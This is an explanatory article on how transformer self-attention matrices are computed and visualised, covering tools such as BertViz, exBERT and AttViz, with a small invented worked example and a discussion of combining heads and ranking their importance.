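# Visualising transformer self-attention: token-to-token curves, head selection and aggregated views

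## What does an attention matrix contain?

A transformer is a neural network that splits a text into small units and updates a list of numbers for each unit, layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and the language models BERT and GPT-2 used it within two years. The transformer's central operation, self-attention, updates each unit's numbers with a weighted mixture of information from the units of the same text. The weights form a table called the attention matrix, and a trained model computes many such tables for every text it processes.

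Attention visualisation means drawing these tables so that a person can inspect them. BertViz, described in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), and exBERT, described in *EXBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2020), are interactive programs that draw the weights as lines between words. Researchers use them to look for traces of grammar or gender bias inside a model. Part of the appeal is that a weight has a plain meaning. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes it as how heavily one word counts when the model computes the next representation of another. The calculation is short enough to follow by hand.

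### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or special symbols that the model treats as single units. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018), and GPT-2 has one of 50,257 (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones break into pieces. In the data that Clark and colleagues used to test for grammar, about 8% of words became more than one token.

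BERT's vocabulary also includes special tokens that don't come from the text. [CLS] opens every input. [SEP] closes it, and also separates the passages when there are two. [MASK] replaces a word that the model has to predict during training.

Each token then gets a learned vector, its embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller of the two main BERT models. The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Without this second vector, BERT could not distinguish "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs".

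These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in both BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which run in parallel, and a feedforward network. The feedforward network processes each position separately, so only the heads move information between token positions, which is a good reason to visualise them.

Both parts add their output to the vector already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the token's embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added at that position. Some of what the heads add comes from other words, so the vector's content gradually moves away from the word printed above it.

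The plain sum holds only if we ignore layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread. BERT follows the original design and normalizes after each addition, which changes the stream itself. GPT-2 normalizes only the input to each part of the layer. Modern models consistently do the same, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

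### Queries, keys and values

Each head has its own learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. It multiplies the vector x_i at position i by each of them to get three shorter vectors: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. In BERT-base, each of these has 64 numbers, because 12 heads share a width of 768. The query and the keys determine how much weight each token receives, and the head then mixes the values in those proportions.

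To find how much token i draws on token j, the head takes the dot product of q_i and k_j: it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The score is high when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. The head divides every score by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and then applies the softmax function to all the scores of token i together. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

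A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d)

If one stacks the queries of all tokens as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys as the rows of K, the whole table comes out in one line:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), with softmax applied to each row

The attention matrix A for a text of n tokens has n rows and n columns. The entry A_ij is the weight from token i to token j, and "token i attends to token j" means that A_ij is large. Row i contains all the weights from token i, called its outgoing attention, and sums to 1. Column j contains all the weights to token j, called its incoming attention.

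Dividing by √d keeps the spread of the scores from growing with d. Vaswani and colleagues show that if the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, the scores would have a standard deviation of 8, and softmax turns gaps of that size into a row with nearly all its weight in one cell. Vaswani and colleagues suspect that training then stalls because small changes in the scores hardly change the output. Dividing by 8 brings the standard deviation back to 1. Clark and colleagues and Hoover and colleagues both leave out the division when they print the formula, although the models they study include it.

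### One row, worked through

The following example, including all its numbers, is invented. The input is "dogs chase cats [SEP]", without the [CLS] token that BERT would put in front. Head a has d = 64, and the second column below lists its dot products for the query of "chase".

| Attended token | Dot product with the query of "chase" | Divided by 8 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
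| dogs | 22.18 | 2.77 | 16 | 0.80 |
| chase | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| cats | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| [SEP] | 5.55 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 20 | 1.00 |

The values in the last column form the "chase" row of head a's attention matrix. Without the division by 8, the exponentials would have been about 4.3 billion for "dogs", 256 for [SEP] and 1 for each of the other tokens, and "dogs" would have received more than 0.9999999 of the weight.

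Each weight depends on how a token's score compares with the others in its row. Adding the same number to all four scores would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the weights unchanged. The weight of 0.80 therefore means that "dogs" scored far above the other tokens in this row, not that its score was high on any absolute scale. Softmax never returns exactly zero for a finite score, and the weights in a row always sum to 1, so the full weight is distributed among the tokens even when none of them is relevant to the head.

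Two more rows complete the example. Head b belongs to the same layer and has learned matrices of its own.

| Head | Attending token (row) | dogs | chase | cats | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | chase | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| b | chase | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| c | cats | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

In head a, the verb attends to its subject, and in head b, to its object. One head could not have put a weight of 0.80 on both, because the weights in a row sum to 1. Vaswani and colleagues give a similar reason for using several heads, arguing that a single head would have to average information that several heads can keep separate. In head c, "cats" attends almost entirely to [SEP], which carries no meaning in the sentence. Such rows are very common in real models.

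The table is not symmetric. The weight from "chase" to "dogs" comes from the query of "chase" and the key of "dogs", while the weight from "dogs" to "chase" comes from the query of "dogs" and the key of "chase", so the two can differ widely. Column totals are not fixed either. In a four-token text, the attention a token receives can add up to anything between nearly 0 and nearly 4.

To turn a matrix of tokens into a table of words, Clark and colleagues added up the weights going to the tokens of a split word and averaged the weights coming from them. This keeps every row total at 1, whereas adding in both directions would give a split word's row a total of 2 or more.

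### From the row to the head's output

The matrix is an intermediate result. To produce its output at position i, the head multiplies each token's value vector by the weight in row i, adds up the products, and passes the sum through one more learned matrix, the output projection W_O:

output_i = (Σ_j A_ij v_j) W_O

For head a at "chase", the sum in the brackets is 0.80 times the value of "dogs", plus 0.05 times the value of "chase", plus 0.05 times the value of "cats", plus 0.10 times the value of [SEP]. W_O maps the resulting 64 numbers to 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream at "chase".

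Vaswani and colleagues instead describe the last step as joining the results of all the layer's heads end to end and multiplying the long vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent, because the large matrix can be cut into one block per head, which turns the product into a sum of one contribution from each head. It therefore makes sense to speak of what a single head adds, and to draw heads one at a time.

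An attention view draws only A from the output formula and omits the value vectors and the output projection. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts are separable. A determines which positions a head moves information from and to, while W_V and W_O determine what it reads from the source position and how it writes to the destination. Two heads with the same A but different W_V would therefore produce identical drawings while writing different things into the stream. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) thus treat the weight as one of two factors in a head's output, the other being the length of the vector it multiplies.

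### BERT, GPT-2 and the attention mask

In BERT, every token can attend to tokens before and after it, so every cell of the matrix can hold weight. In GPT-2, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every cell above the diagonal is zero and the matrix is triangular. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, express this by defining A_ij only for j ≤ i.

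The difference follows from what the two models learn to do. GPT-2 is autoregressive, so it learns to predict each token from those before it, a task that would be trivial if it had access to the token it was predicting. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes autoregressive models as the most common type of transformer model. BERT instead learns to fill in missing tokens. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random as targets, replaced most of those with [MASK], and trained the model to recover the originals from the context on both sides.

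An attention mask, the model's rule about which positions may attend to which, produces the triangle. It is unrelated to the [MASK] token. Before softmax, the model sets every forbidden score to minus infinity, and because e to the power of minus infinity is 0, the resulting attention weight is 0. Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used software library for transformers, shows such a mask for a five-token text on its documentation page *Attention backends*. The mask is a grid with 0 on and below the diagonal and minus infinity above it. The software adds this grid to the scores, which leaves the permitted scores unchanged and sets the forbidden ones to minus infinity.

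Because the scores are removed before softmax, the remaining weights in each row still sum to 1. Applying GPT-2's rule to the scores of head a removes "cats" and [SEP] from the row "chase". The remaining exponentials, 16 and 1, total 17, so the row becomes 0.94, 0.06, 0, 0. The weight on "dogs" rises from 0.80 to 0.94 even though its score is the same. The first token of a GPT-2 input can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is exactly 1 in every head and on every text.

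Head b could not exist in GPT-2 as it stands, because "chase" would have to attend to "cats", which comes later. A GPT-2 head can connect this verb and object only in the row for "cats", where the object attends to the verb. Hoover and colleagues describe the same problem for prepositions, whose objects also come later.

The triangle comes from the masking rule rather than from training. Hugging Face lets users switch the rule off in a trained model with a single setting, to encode texts with it. The learned matrices stay the same, but the upper half of the table fills up. Devlin and colleagues describe BERT-base and the original GPT as nearly identical in architecture apart from the masking.

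Papers use opposite names for the direction of the same triangular attention pattern. Devlin and colleagues call the GPT design left-to-right because it processes text in that order, while Vig and Belinkov call GPT-2's attention right-to-left because each token attends to the ones on its left.

### How many matrices one text produces

BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention matrices for a single input. GPT-2 small has the same layout, while BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each and produces 384. The learned matrices W_Q and W_K are fixed after training, but the queries and keys depend on the text, so each new input produces a new set of attention matrices.

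Heads are usually labelled by layer and number, so 5-3 means layer 5, head 3. Not all sources start counting from the same number. Vig and Belinkov start at 0, so their layer 4, head 11 is the twelfth head of the fifth layer.

A visualisation program can request attention weights from the model library instead of calculating them. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library returns one block of numbers per layer, with a full table for each head. The tables contain the weights after softmax, but not the scores or the value vectors. Clark and colleagues fed BERT-base passages of up to 128 tokens. At that length, each table has 16,384 cells, and the 144 tables together hold about 2.4 million weights.

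## How are the weights drawn as curves between tokens?

People visualised attention weights before the transformer existed. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* traces the practice to the heat maps that Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio published in 2015 with an earlier kind of translation model. A heat map shows the attention matrix as a grid, with each cell shaded by its weight. In translation, one side of the grid lists the source words and the other lists the translated words, so the shading suggests which source words the model used for each translated word.

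By 2018, several research groups had replaced the grid with two columns of words connected by lines. Hendrik Strobelt and Sebastian Gehrmann, who later worked on exBERT, used this layout in Seq2Seq-Vis, a debugging tool. The layout suited translation well because there were already two texts to put side by side.

Transformers made attention harder to visualise because each layer produces several attention matrices at once. In 2017, Llion Jones, a co-author of *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote a tool that overlays the patterns of several heads in a layer, and it became part of the Tensor2Tensor software library. Jones built it for the original transformer, which has an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. In *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, Vig (2019) adapted the tool to BERT, which has only an encoder, and GPT-2, which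 has only a decoder. He also added two views and released the result as BertViz. Hoover and colleagues released exBERT the same year and credit BertViz as an inspiration.

### From a matrix to a drawing

Jones's layout survives in BertViz as the head view, which draws one layer at a time. Its inputs are the attention weights and the list of tokens. It doesn't need the model itself, so it works for any standard transformer whose weights come in the right format, according to the BertViz documentation. The program then builds the drawing in five steps:

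1. It reads the attention matrices of the layer that the user picked.
2. It lists the tokens in a column on the left, and again in the same order on the right.
3. For each selected head, it draws a line from token i on the left to token j on the right for every cell A_ij.
4. It makes the line heavier the larger A_ij is, by varying its width or its opacity.
5. It gives each head its own colour.

exBERT uses the same arrangement with curved lines. The curvature carries no information in either program, and neither does the length of a line, which depends only on how far apart the two tokens are in the text.

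In a drawing of the invented sentence "dogs chase cats [SEP]", both columns list the four tokens from top to bottom. With only head a selected, four lines leave "chase" on the left. The line to "dogs" rises one row and is by far the heaviest, with a weight of 0.80. The level line to "chase" and the line sloping down to "cats" each have a weight of 0.05. The line to [SEP] drops two rows and has a weight of 0.10. The other three tokens on the left also have four lines each, making 16 in total. GPT-2's attention mask would leave only 10, none of them sloping downwards.

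Adding head b in a second colour produces a second heavy line, from "chase" down to "cats". The heavy lines now appear to fork from the verb to its subject and its object, although no single head produces both. Both heads also give [SEP] a weight of 0.10, so those lines follow the same path and one colour can hide the other.

In head c, "cats" has one heavy line, which goes to [SEP] and has a weight of 0.95. The other weights in that row are 0.03 for "dogs" and 0.01 each for "chase" and "cats". If a weight of 1 were drawn 10 pixels wide, these lines would be 0.3 and 0.1 pixels wide, so they would appear on screen only as faint traces. A reader would hardly notice that "dogs" receives three times as much weight as "chase".

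### Why the text appears twice

Self-attention involves only one text, but the drawing repeats it in a second column. Hoover and colleagues explain that A is not symmetric, so a drawing has to separate a token's outgoing attention from its incoming attention. With a single copy of the sentence, the lines for the weight from "chase" to "dogs" and the weight from "dogs" to "chase" would connect the same two words, and the reader would need some mark on each line to tell them apart.

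Marking a line's direction is hard enough that *An Extended Evaluation of the Readability of Tapered, Animated, and Textured Directed-Edge Representations* (Holten, Isenberg and colleagues, 2011) lists fifteen ways to do it from three rounds of experiments, including arrowheads, tapering lines and colour gradients. Placing the tokens in two columns makes all of these unnecessary, because every line runs from left to right. It also simplifies the line for a token's attention to itself, which is level instead of a loop.

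The lines leaving a token on the left show the weights in its row of the attention matrix, and the lines arriving at a token on the right show the weights in its column.

Researchers who study network drawings call this a bipartite layout. In *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations*, Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues (2022) point out that links between neighbours appear as parallel lines and that many links into one node form a fan. Both shapes occur in attention views. Vig shows a GPT-2 head in which each word of "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy" attends to the word before it, which produces parallel lines that each rise one step. If every token attends to the same token, the lines converge on it in a fan.

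### Hovering, freezing and filtering

A single BERT head produces 400 lines for a sentence of 20 tokens, so exBERT shows only one token's outgoing or incoming attention when the user points at it. Pointing at "chase" on the left leaves the four lines of its row, and pointing at [SEP] on the right leaves the four lines of its column. A click keeps the selection in place when the user moves the mouse away.

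BertViz also filters by token. When the user selects a token on the left, the program shades the tokens on the right according to their weights. The shading shows the same weights as the lines, but it is easier to read where several faint lines run close together.

In exBERT, pointing at a token also opens a box with the model's most probable words. BERT predicts the word at that position, while GPT-2 predicts the next one. Hoover and colleagues used the sentence "The man visited the nurse and told him to attend to his patients" and pointed at "told". GPT-2 gave "her" a probability of 90% as the next word and "him" only 6%. These probabilities come from the whole model, so the lines shown for one layer explain them only partly, if at all.

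exBERT places a grid on either side of the drawing, with a row for every token and a column for every head. The left grid shows how much attention each head sends out of each token, and the right grid shows how much each head sends into it. The grids help the user decide which head to draw, since a dark cell on the right means that one head directs a lot of attention to that token. Because every row sums to 1, an outgoing figure can distinguish heads only if it covers some of the attended tokens rather than all of them. Incoming totals have no such restriction.

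BERT accepts two sentences in one input, and BertViz can filter the lines by sentence. Vig's example pairs "the cat sat on the mat" with "the cat lay on the rug". If the user chooses the setting from sentence A to sentence B, BertViz shows only lines from the first sentence to the second. The model still computed each token's attention weights over both sentences and the special tokens, so the visible lines from a token may represent only a small part of its total weight of 1. A token with no heavy line under this filter may attend to its own sentence instead. exBERT has no equivalent filter because it treats every input as a single sequence.

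For encoder-decoder models, BertViz has a menu that switches between attention within the source, attention within the output and attention from the output to the source. In the last case, the two columns contain different texts, as they did in the early translation drawings. exBERT's other controls combine heads, hide special tokens or replace a word with [MASK].

### The model view

The head view requires the user to pick a layer first, which is awkward when they don't know which of the 144 heads to look at. BertViz's model view draws all the heads at once in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Each cell shows a miniature of that head's lines without readable words. Clicking a cell enlarges it and shows the tokens.

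At this size, only the overall shape is visible. In Vig's example from GPT-2, head 1 in layer 0 focuses on the same token and appears as level lines, while head 2 in layer 2 focuses on the previous token and appears as the ladder. BertViz counts from 0, so these are the first and third layers. The example shows only 36 of the model's 144 heads, because Vig left out layers 6 to 11 and heads 6 to 11 to keep the picture legible.

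*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* suggests using the thumbnails to study how BERT decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. A user would look for heads that connect words across the two sentences. In the model view, these heads have a cross-hatch pattern, as in layer 3, head 0, because lines from the first sentence run down to the second and lines from the second run up to the first. The user can then open one of these heads in the head view to see which words it connects. The pattern makes a head a candidate, but it can't establish that BERT relies on that head to detect paraphrases.

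### The neuron view

Both of these views start from finished weights. The neuron view goes back one stage and shows how a head arrived at them. "Neuron" here means one of the numbers in a query or key vector, of which there are 64 per head in GPT-2 small. The user selects a token on the left, and the view sets out the calculation in columns:

| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| Query q | The 64 numbers of the selected token's query |
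| Key k | The 64 numbers of each attended token's key |
| q × k, elementwise | The 64 products of matching numbers, before addition |
| q · k | The sum of those products, which is the dot product |
| Softmax | The attention weight, after division by √d and softmax |

Blue cells are positive and orange cells negative, with stronger colour for larger values. Unlike the other views, the elementwise column shows the individual products that add up to the dot product. In the invented example, the dot product between the query of "chase" and the key of "dogs" is 22.18. That total could come from a single product of about 22, or from 64 products of about 0.35 each. Both would give the same weight and line, but one pair of numbers would account for the pattern only in the first case.

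Vig applies the view to layer 1, head 10 of GPT-2. In this head, the selected token attends most to its near neighbours and steadily less to tokens further back, except for the first token. This pattern resembles a context window without a sharp cutoff.

The columns suggest why the weights fall with distance. The query vectors of all tokens except the first look almost the same, so they hardly depend on the word. At a handful of the 64 vector positions, the product of query and key shrinks as the distance between tokens grows, which lowers the dot product. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. If the scaled score fell by 0.5 with every step back, for example, each weight would be e^−0.5, or about 0.61, times the weight one token nearer.

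Vig concludes that the pattern is largely independent of the text's content. The similarity of the queries supports this but doesn't prove it, because the score also depends on the keys, which could still vary with the words. Running the head on many unrelated sentences would be a stronger test. Vig also suggests that one could change the rate of decay by altering the few neurons responsible, perhaps to give the model a longer context for scientific texts than for children's stories. He doesn't try this in either of his papers on the tool.

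The neuron view is also harder to apply to other models. It needs the query and key vectors, which the Hugging Face library doesn't return, so Vig had to modify the model code. The view works only with BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, according to the BertViz documentation. Even this view omits value vectors, which Vig listed as future work in 2019, and the documentation still describes it in terms of queries and keys.

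### Curves or heat maps?

A heat map and a set of curves can show the same n² weights. In a heat map, each weight has its own cell, so none overlap, but the reader has to trace a row to one label and a column to another. A curve runs directly from one token to another, which makes a single strong connection easier to follow.

The drawback is that the curves cross. Any two tokens on the left and any two on the right are joined by four curves, and exactly one pair of those curves crosses. A full drawing for n tokens therefore has (n(n − 1)/2)² pairs of crossing curves, which is 36 for four tokens, 36,100 for 20 tokens and about 1.5 million for 50. The drawing stays readable only because most weights are small and their curves are almost invisible.

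The curves can mislead when attention is spread out. If a token divides its attention evenly among 50 tokens, each curve has a weight of 0.02, a fortieth of the 0.80 between "chase" and "dogs". The token looks inactive, although its row of weights sums to 1, as every row does. A heat map of the same row is also pale, but its cells have fixed positions and sizes, so a reader can stretch the colour scale without making them overlap.

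Research on network drawings gives some evidence of how much this matters to readers. A network is a set of nodes joined by links. It can be drawn as a node-link diagram, with dots placed freely on the page and lines between them, or as an adjacency matrix, a grid that marks which nodes link to which. An attention matrix is an adjacency matrix with weights in place of the marks.

Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004), in *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, compared node-link diagrams with matrices on random networks of 20, 50 and 100 nodes, at densities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Participants performed seven tasks, such as finding the most connected node or a link between two nodes. According to Fekete's summary in *Matrix-Based Visualization of Graphs* (2014), node-link diagrams were preferable for small, sparse networks of 20 nodes. Matrices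 were more readable for dense networks and for those with more than 20 nodes, except when the task was to find a path through several nodes. This exception matters little for a view of one layer, since each weight describes a single step from one token to another.

Larger experiments later favoured lines, but on much sparser networks. In *Understanding Node-Link and Matrix Visualizations of Networks* (2019), Ren, Marusich and colleagues gave 600 people recruited online either a network with 20 nodes and 19 links or one with 50 nodes and 71 links. Participants answered faster and more accurately with node-link diagrams than with matrices. The advantage was smaller for the 50-node network, and the gap in speed narrowed as participants got used to the matrices.

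Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov, in *Node-link or Adjacency Matrices* (2019), tested 864 people on 14 tasks using two real networks, one of 258 cooking ingredients with 1,090 links and one of 332 airports with 2,126 links. Node-link diagrams worked better for most questions about connections, while matrices worked better for finding the common neighbours of two nodes and for some tasks about groups. The paper also cites an experiment by Alper and colleagues in which matrices were better for comparing networks with weighted links, which is closer to the case of attention.

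A BERT head is denser than any of these networks. With 50 tokens it has 2,500 weights, none exactly zero, so its density is 1. By that measure, the results for dense networks apply and favour the heat map. But if nearly all of each token's weight goes to one other token, only about 50 lines are visible, and the drawing resembles the sparse networks on which lines did well. Curves are therefore a reasonable choice for focused heads, and heat maps for heads that spread their attention.

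These three experiments used node-link diagrams with nodes placed freely on the page, whereas an attention view fixes the tokens in two columns. Abdelaal and colleagues tested the two-column layout as well. They recruited 240 people online and kept the 150 who passed checks for attention and time spent, aiming for about 50 per layout. Participants saw static images without colour. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

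| Question | Nodes | Two columns | Matrix | Node-link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the highlighted node have more incoming or outgoing links? | 50 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Which of two networks has more links? | 500 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Which of four reference networks does this one resemble? | 500 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| How many clusters are there? | 500 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The question about incoming and outgoing links is the closest to reading attention. The two-column layout and the matrix worked equally well for it, and both worked better than the node-link diagram, which supports printing the text twice. The two-column layout was the worst for judging how many links a network has. Abdelaal and colleagues attribute this to overlapping lines and to the transparency meant to reduce clutter. The denser the network, the lighter and smoother the lines appear, which can mislead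 an untrained reader. The same would apply to a head with widely spread attention.

None of these experiments used attention weights. Abdelaal and colleagues ordered the nodes to bring out clusters, whereas tokens have to stay in reading order. Their images also lacked the interactive controls that BertViz and exBERT offer. They dropped a planned task on incoming and outgoing links in networks of 500 nodes because it was unrealistic without interaction. Hovering over a token changes the task considerably because it cuts the display from n² lines to that token's n lines, which don't cross because they start from a single point.

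## What do selecting heads and masking tokens change?

Selecting heads changes only the display. BERT-base computes all 144 attention matrices whichever heads the user picks, and the selection determines which matrices the program shows and how it combines them. Replacing a word with [MASK] changes the input, so the model has to run again and every matrix can change.

### Overlaying heads or adding them

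Jones's viewer in Tensor2Tensor and the head view in BertViz overlay the selected heads, each in its own colour. Selecting heads a and b from the running example therefore puts eight lines on the row for "chase", two to each token. Jones's viewer also places a strip over every word, with one colour per head. *AttViz* (Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues, 2020) describes the strip as a summary of how the word's attention is distributed across the heads.

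Overlaying heads doesn't change their attention weights. In the code of *babi attention*, a program that draws heads in the same style, the opacity of each line equals its attention weight. Switching a head off sets the opacity of its lines to 0 and leaves the other heads' lines unchanged. Switching a head off in a viewer is therefore different from ablation, which disables the head inside the model and measures the effect on the output.

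The overlay gets crowded quickly. Twelve heads on a sentence of 20 tokens produce 4,800 lines, with twelve lines on each path.

exBERT adds the weights of the selected heads instead, and draws one set of curves for the total. In the 2019 preprint on the tool, Hoover and colleagues write 4-[0,3,9] for the sum of the attention of heads 0, 3 and 9 in layer 4. The program's documentation promises more than plain sums: according to Hoover and colleagues, a user can view any linear combination of heads, meaning that each head's weights can count more or less in the total.

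If H is the set of selected heads, |H| is their number, and A_ij^(h) is the weight from token i to token j in head h, the three ways of combining heads are:

Sum: S_ij = Σ_{h∈H} A_ij^(h)

Mean: M_ij = S_ij / |H|

Weighted combination: C_ij = Σ_{h∈H} w_h A_ij^(h)

Each row of a single head sums to 1, so a row of the combined matrix adds up to |H| when the heads are summed, 1 when they are averaged, and the sum of the factors w_h when they are weighted. The table shows these totals for the "chase" row.

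| Row for "chase" | dogs | chase | cats | [SEP] | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head a | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Head b | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Mean | 0.425 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.75 × a + 0.25 × b | 0.6125 | 0.05 | 0.2375 | 0.10 | 1 |
| a − b | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |

In the mean of the two heads, "chase" attends equally to its subject and its object, with 0.425 on each, although neither head has this pattern. Two heads that each split their attention evenly between "dogs" and "cats" would give the same mean, so a reader can tell specialised heads from evenly split ones in the overlay but not in the aggregated view.

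The sum and the mean differ only by the factor |H|. If a program scales its curves so that the heaviest one always has the same width, the two look identical. If it uses the weight directly as the opacity, it has to cap or rescale any sum above 1. In both cases, the 0.85 in the sum is out of a possible 2, not 1.

Subtracting one head from another is also a linear combination, with factors of 1 and −1. The result in the last row is useful for comparing two heads because everything they have in common cancels out. Cells can be negative, which a curve's width can't show, and the row sums to 0, so the result is no longer attention.

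Averaging over a whole layer can also hide a pattern. Suppose head a puts 0.80 of the weight from "chase" on "dogs", while the other eleven heads in its layer each put 0.95 on [SEP] and 0.01 on "dogs". The mean weight on "dogs" is then 0.91 / 12, or about 0.08, while [SEP] gets about 0.88. A reader who saw only these means would conclude that the layer ignores the subject of the sentence.

A more basic reason to be careful with averaged attention matrices is that the model never computes them. An average would describe the layer's mixing properly only if all the heads shared the same W_V and W_O, and they don't. Combining heads from different layers is even harder, because later layers attend to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed.

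### Mean, maximum and entropy in AttViz

AttViz is an online tool that draws summaries across heads. It is intended mainly for models that classify texts, where a single word, such as an insult, can decide the class. *Exploring Neural Language Models via Analysis of Local and Global Self-Attention Spaces* (Škrlj, Sheehan and colleagues, 2021) extends AttViz with an offline library for comparing heads over a whole dataset.

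AttViz uses only the diagonal of each attention matrix, which holds the weight each token gives itself, and draws no lines between tokens. Škrlj and colleagues call this weight "self-attention", a much narrower meaning than usual. The weights form a table with a row for each head and a column for each token. AttViz then summarises each column by its mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation and entropy, and plots these summaries along the text like a time series.

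In both head a and head b, the column for "chase" contains 0.05 twice, so the mean, maximum and minimum are all 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0. AttViz would show the two heads as identical at this word, although one attends from the verb to its subject and the other from the verb to its object. Škrlj and colleagues acknowledge that relations between tokens are outside the tool's focus. They also found that only a few heads gave individual tokens a high value, and suggest that the other heads may handle these relations.

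The entropy is harder to read. Normally, the entropy of a set of probabilities p is −Σ p log p. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability, and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The two papers on AttViz each define something slightly different:

- Škrlj and colleagues (2020) use the probability of observing each weight in the token's column, and divide the total by the number of distinct weights.
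- Škrlj and colleagues (2021) put the weights themselves into the formula, with the same division.

For "chase", the 2020 formula gives 0, because the only value in the column has a probability of 1. The 2021 formula gives 0.30 with natural logarithms. The 2021 version isn't strictly an entropy, because a token's weights on itself in different heads don't have to sum to 1. The quantity −x log x is largest when x is about 0.37, so heads with middling weights add the most to the total, and heads with weights near 0 or 1 add little. A high value therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the heads disagree.

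In the main demonstration, Škrlj and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base to sort BBC news articles into five topics. The dataset has 2,225 articles, and the model classified whole documents with 96% accuracy. In a short passage about homes and spending in the UK, the words "trillion" and "uk" had high attention values in some heads. The model correctly labelled the passage as business, with politics almost as probable. The words fit the label, but the example doesn't test whether the model would have chosen another topic without them.

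The same summaries are more informative on full attention matrices. The maximum of heads a and b gives "chase" a weight of 0.80 on both "dogs" and "cats", so a strong link stays visible even if only one head in the layer has it. However, the row no longer sums to 1 (here it sums to 1.75), and the reader still can't see which head supplied which weight.

Entropy is normally calculated for a single row of attention weights, where it measures how widely a token spreads its attention. The row for "chase" has an entropy of 0.71 in both head a and head b, but the mean of the two rows has an entropy of 1.11, against a maximum of 1.39 for four tokens. In general, the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. An averaged view therefore makes attention look at least as spread out as it is on average in the individual heads, and usually more so.

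### Choosing heads by importance

Summaries avoid the problem of choosing among 144 heads. The alternative is to choose heads by how much they affect the model's output, and draw those. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, introduced a widely used score for this purpose. They attach a switch ξ_h to each head, so that a layer adds up ξ_h × output_h over its heads. With every switch at 1, the model runs normally, and setting a switch to 0 removes the head. The importance of head h is

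I_h = average over texts of |∂L / ∂ξ_h|

L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. The derivative ∂L/∂ξ_h measures how quickly the loss changes when one turns the head down slightly. Michel and colleagues found that taking the absolute value was crucial, because a head that helps on some texts and hurts on others would otherwise appear to do nothing. Calculating the scores for all the heads takes one forward and one backward pass per text, whereas removing each head of BERT-base in turn would take 144 separate evaluations.

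Michel and colleagues tested whether the score identifies dispensable heads by removing heads, starting with the least important, from an English-to-French translation model and from a BERT-base model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They could remove 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without a noticeable loss of quality, but performance fell sharply when they removed more. Ranking heads by the score also worked better than ranking them by how much performance dropped when each was removed alone.

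Most heads hardly matter individually. When Michel and colleagues removed the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder one at a time, only 8 removals made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and four of those improved it. The other 88 heads may still contribute. If two heads supply the same information, the model can lose either one without much harm, so both may get a low score. The sharp drop in performance after 20% or 40% of heads are removed is consistent with this explanation.

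Attention weights themselves are a poor guide to importance, according to Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*. They developed a score for every cell of the attention matrix:

Attr_h(A) = A_h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA) / ∂A_h dα

F is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, A contains the weights of all the heads in the layer, and ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell. In practice, one scales all of the layer's attention weights from zero to their real values in 20 steps, and at each step measures how strongly F responds to a small change in each weight. The score is the average response multiplied by the actual weight, so a large weight that barely affects F gets a low score. The intermediate steps use rows that sum to less than 1, which the model never produces by itself.

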